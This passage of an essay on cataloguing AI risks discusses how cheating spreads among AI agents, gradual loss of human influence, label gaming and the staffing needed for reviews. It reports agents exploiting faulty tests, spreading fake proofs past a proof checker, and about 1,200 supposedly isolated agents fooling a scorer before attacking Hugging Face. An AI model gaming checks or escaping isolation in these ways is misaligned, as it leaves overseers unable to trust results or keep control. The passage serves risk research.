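Warnings worked well if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 20% cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always last.

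Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a curator shouldn't turn this result into a general claim about Claude.

Vaid used only programming tasks with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments. There is some evidence that cheating can spread without either condition. Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a flaw in the proof checker without any prompting. Fake proofs spread to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes while other agents complained about them, according to the technology site tbreak. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that in a real incident about 1,200 agents that should have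 been isolated worked together on ways to fool an automated scorer, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents were coordinating more than imitating one another, so the incident supports Vaid's conclusions only indirectly.

| Field | Cheating that spreads between AI agents |
|---|---|
| Evidence level | Shown in research, with a related real incident |
| Possible severity | Mostly wasted or unreliable work so far; much higher if agents do safety checks or control important systems |
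| Mitigation status | Early warnings, rejection and audits: tested, partly effective. Hidden tests before acceptance: proposed. Deleting rejected cheats from the record: proposed |
| Detection status | Very good for one kind of cheat in an experiment; unknown elsewhere |
| Who could act | Whoever runs the team of agents, and the models' developers |
| Who supplied the entry | A business school researcher, for whom a striking result is an advantage |
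| Last review | December 2026 |

The mitigation field here needs a status for each measure, not just for the risk as a whole, because some measures have test results and others are only suggestions. The detection field needs the same caution as a vendor's coverage figure, because a high detection rate doesn't mean the problem is solved. The reviewer recognised more than 99% of the cheats, but many agents copied them.

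The entry also applies to the group rather than to any one agent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. A developer that tested each agent alone could honestly report a cheating rate of 7%.

### Gradual loss of human influence

The format works least well for a risk with no attacker and no first incident, such as people gradually losing their influence over society as AI takes over economic and political roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the argument that this could happen. Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known case for it in 2025.

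According to this argument, governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, employers will replace their staff. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may make it harder for them to organise. These changes reinforce each other, and the result could be irreversible even if nobody planned it and no AI system tried to seize power. Proponents admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

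Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of this story reduce to two other risks: AI systems that don't do what people want, and a few people gaining extreme power. If machines do all the work, the income still goes to the people who own them, and governments can tax it. Davidson guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those risks. He also expects people to respond as the problems emerge, since a gradual process gives them time to understand it.

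Defenders of the argument answer that property and taxes depend on the state, whose loyalty is in doubt. Formal ownership may not bring control either. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no real say in how the government spends them. That example also counts against the argument, because English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which nobody at the time could have overlooked. Jedlička similarly objects that the scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but not the strikes, laws and political movements that might reverse the trend. Such resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could also fail or cause serious conflict.

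| Field | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|
| Evidence level | Argued for |
| Possible severity | Permanent and worldwide, if it happens; people disagree about which losses of influence are harmful |
| Mitigation status | Proposed; none tested against the whole process |
| Detection status | No agreed measure |
| Who could act | Legislatures, employers, voters and AI developers, none of them alone |
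| Who supplied the entry | AI safety researchers, whose field gains attention if others take the risk seriously |
| Last review | December 2026 |

Every row of this record involves a disputed judgment. On severity, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence, and that judging this outcome involves deciding which forms of influence matter. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. On that view, some of the proposed mitigations belong under "not advisable".

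Detection is difficult for a different reason. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they had already given up their authority, and leaves finding the tipping points to future research. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how real conversations with AI can distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. These distortions can be measured, but the paper distinguishes them from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A curator who entered the measurement as "detection" would repeat the mistake of counting a rule for one procedure as coverage of a whole technique.

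Earlier attempts at a fixed format had the same problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) scores risks on a standard set of dimensions, but for gradual loss of control it lists several of them as "variable", including which entity causes the harm.

One remedy is to break the argument into steps and give each its own evidence level. Economists can measure whether employers replace workers with AI. Political scientists can study whether governments that depend on oil revenue listen less to their citizens, which is suggestive evidence about governments that might depend on revenue from AI. Nobody can observe that a loss of influence is permanent until it is too late to act. The entry should carry the level of its weakest step, so it would stay at "argued for" even if the first two steps became well established. It should also link to the entries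 for misaligned AI and concentrated power, so a reader who agrees with Davidson can find the risk there.

### Empty fields, gamed labels and missed reviews

Seven fields for each of the 1,725 risks in the MIT repository would make 12,075 cells, most of them empty at first. If curators filled them with guesses, the format would be worse than useless. The list of statuses needs one more option, "not assessed", which should be the default in every field. "None sought" means that somebody has checked for research and found none, so curators shouldn't use it for entries nobody has checked. A page full of "not assessed" would look unimpressive, but it would let readers distinguish missing assessments from unfavorable findings.

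Gaming is harder to prevent. A vendor would like its product to count as "tested with result", and the easiest way to earn that label is to run a weak test. The five defences in *AutoDojo* that looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks would all have earned it. Curators should therefore grant the status only if the tester gives the model version, the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapted to the defence, and who paid for the test. They should list failures under the same label as successes. A developer may also prefer "not advisable", since it excuses inaction, so that status should require a written reason and a second curator's agreement. The maintainers shouldn't publish the share of risks with a tested mitigation, because companies would soon advertise it.

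This mostly makes it easier for competitors and researchers to spot exaggeration. It doesn't stop a contributor from lying about a test, but a public catalogue may not be able to do more.

Reviews will certainly lapse, so each entry should have an expiry date, after which the website automatically marks it as overdue. The old text stays up, but readers shouldn't mistake it for current advice. A review every three months makes sense for prompt injection, because figures for it can become outdated within months. Anthropic published the results for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Opus 5 in July, and has since called another model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust on the same benchmark. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A yearly review is probably enough for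 the gradual loss of influence, where the arguments change more slowly than the models.

### What a small team could maintain

Two full-time curators might have about 3,000 working hours a year between them. If new entries, corrections and correspondence take half of that, 1,500 hours remain for reviews. Reviewing 20 fast-moving entries four times a year, at 10 hours per review, would take 800 hours. Reviewing another 100 entries once a year, at seven hours each, would take the other 700. The team could keep about 120 complete entries up to date. Even a two-hour annual check of each of the 1,725 risks in the MIT repository would take 3,450 hours, which is more than the curators' combined working hours.

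These numbers are guesses, but doubling the staff or halving the time per review wouldn't change the conclusion much. A small team should maintain a short list of complete entries and leave the rest in a searchable index, marked "not assessed". Merging duplicates would help. The team could choose which entries to complete by possible severity and by how many readers could act on them, and reserve a few places for severe risks that nobody yet knows how to address.

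Software can do some of the searching. Google's researchers found injections by matching known phrases, had an AI model sort the results, and then checked the remaining ones by hand. Curators could look for new papers and incidents in a similar way. They should still set the evidence level themselves, since the OECD monitor's entry shows how easily an automated summary can misreport a researcher's discovery as a harm.
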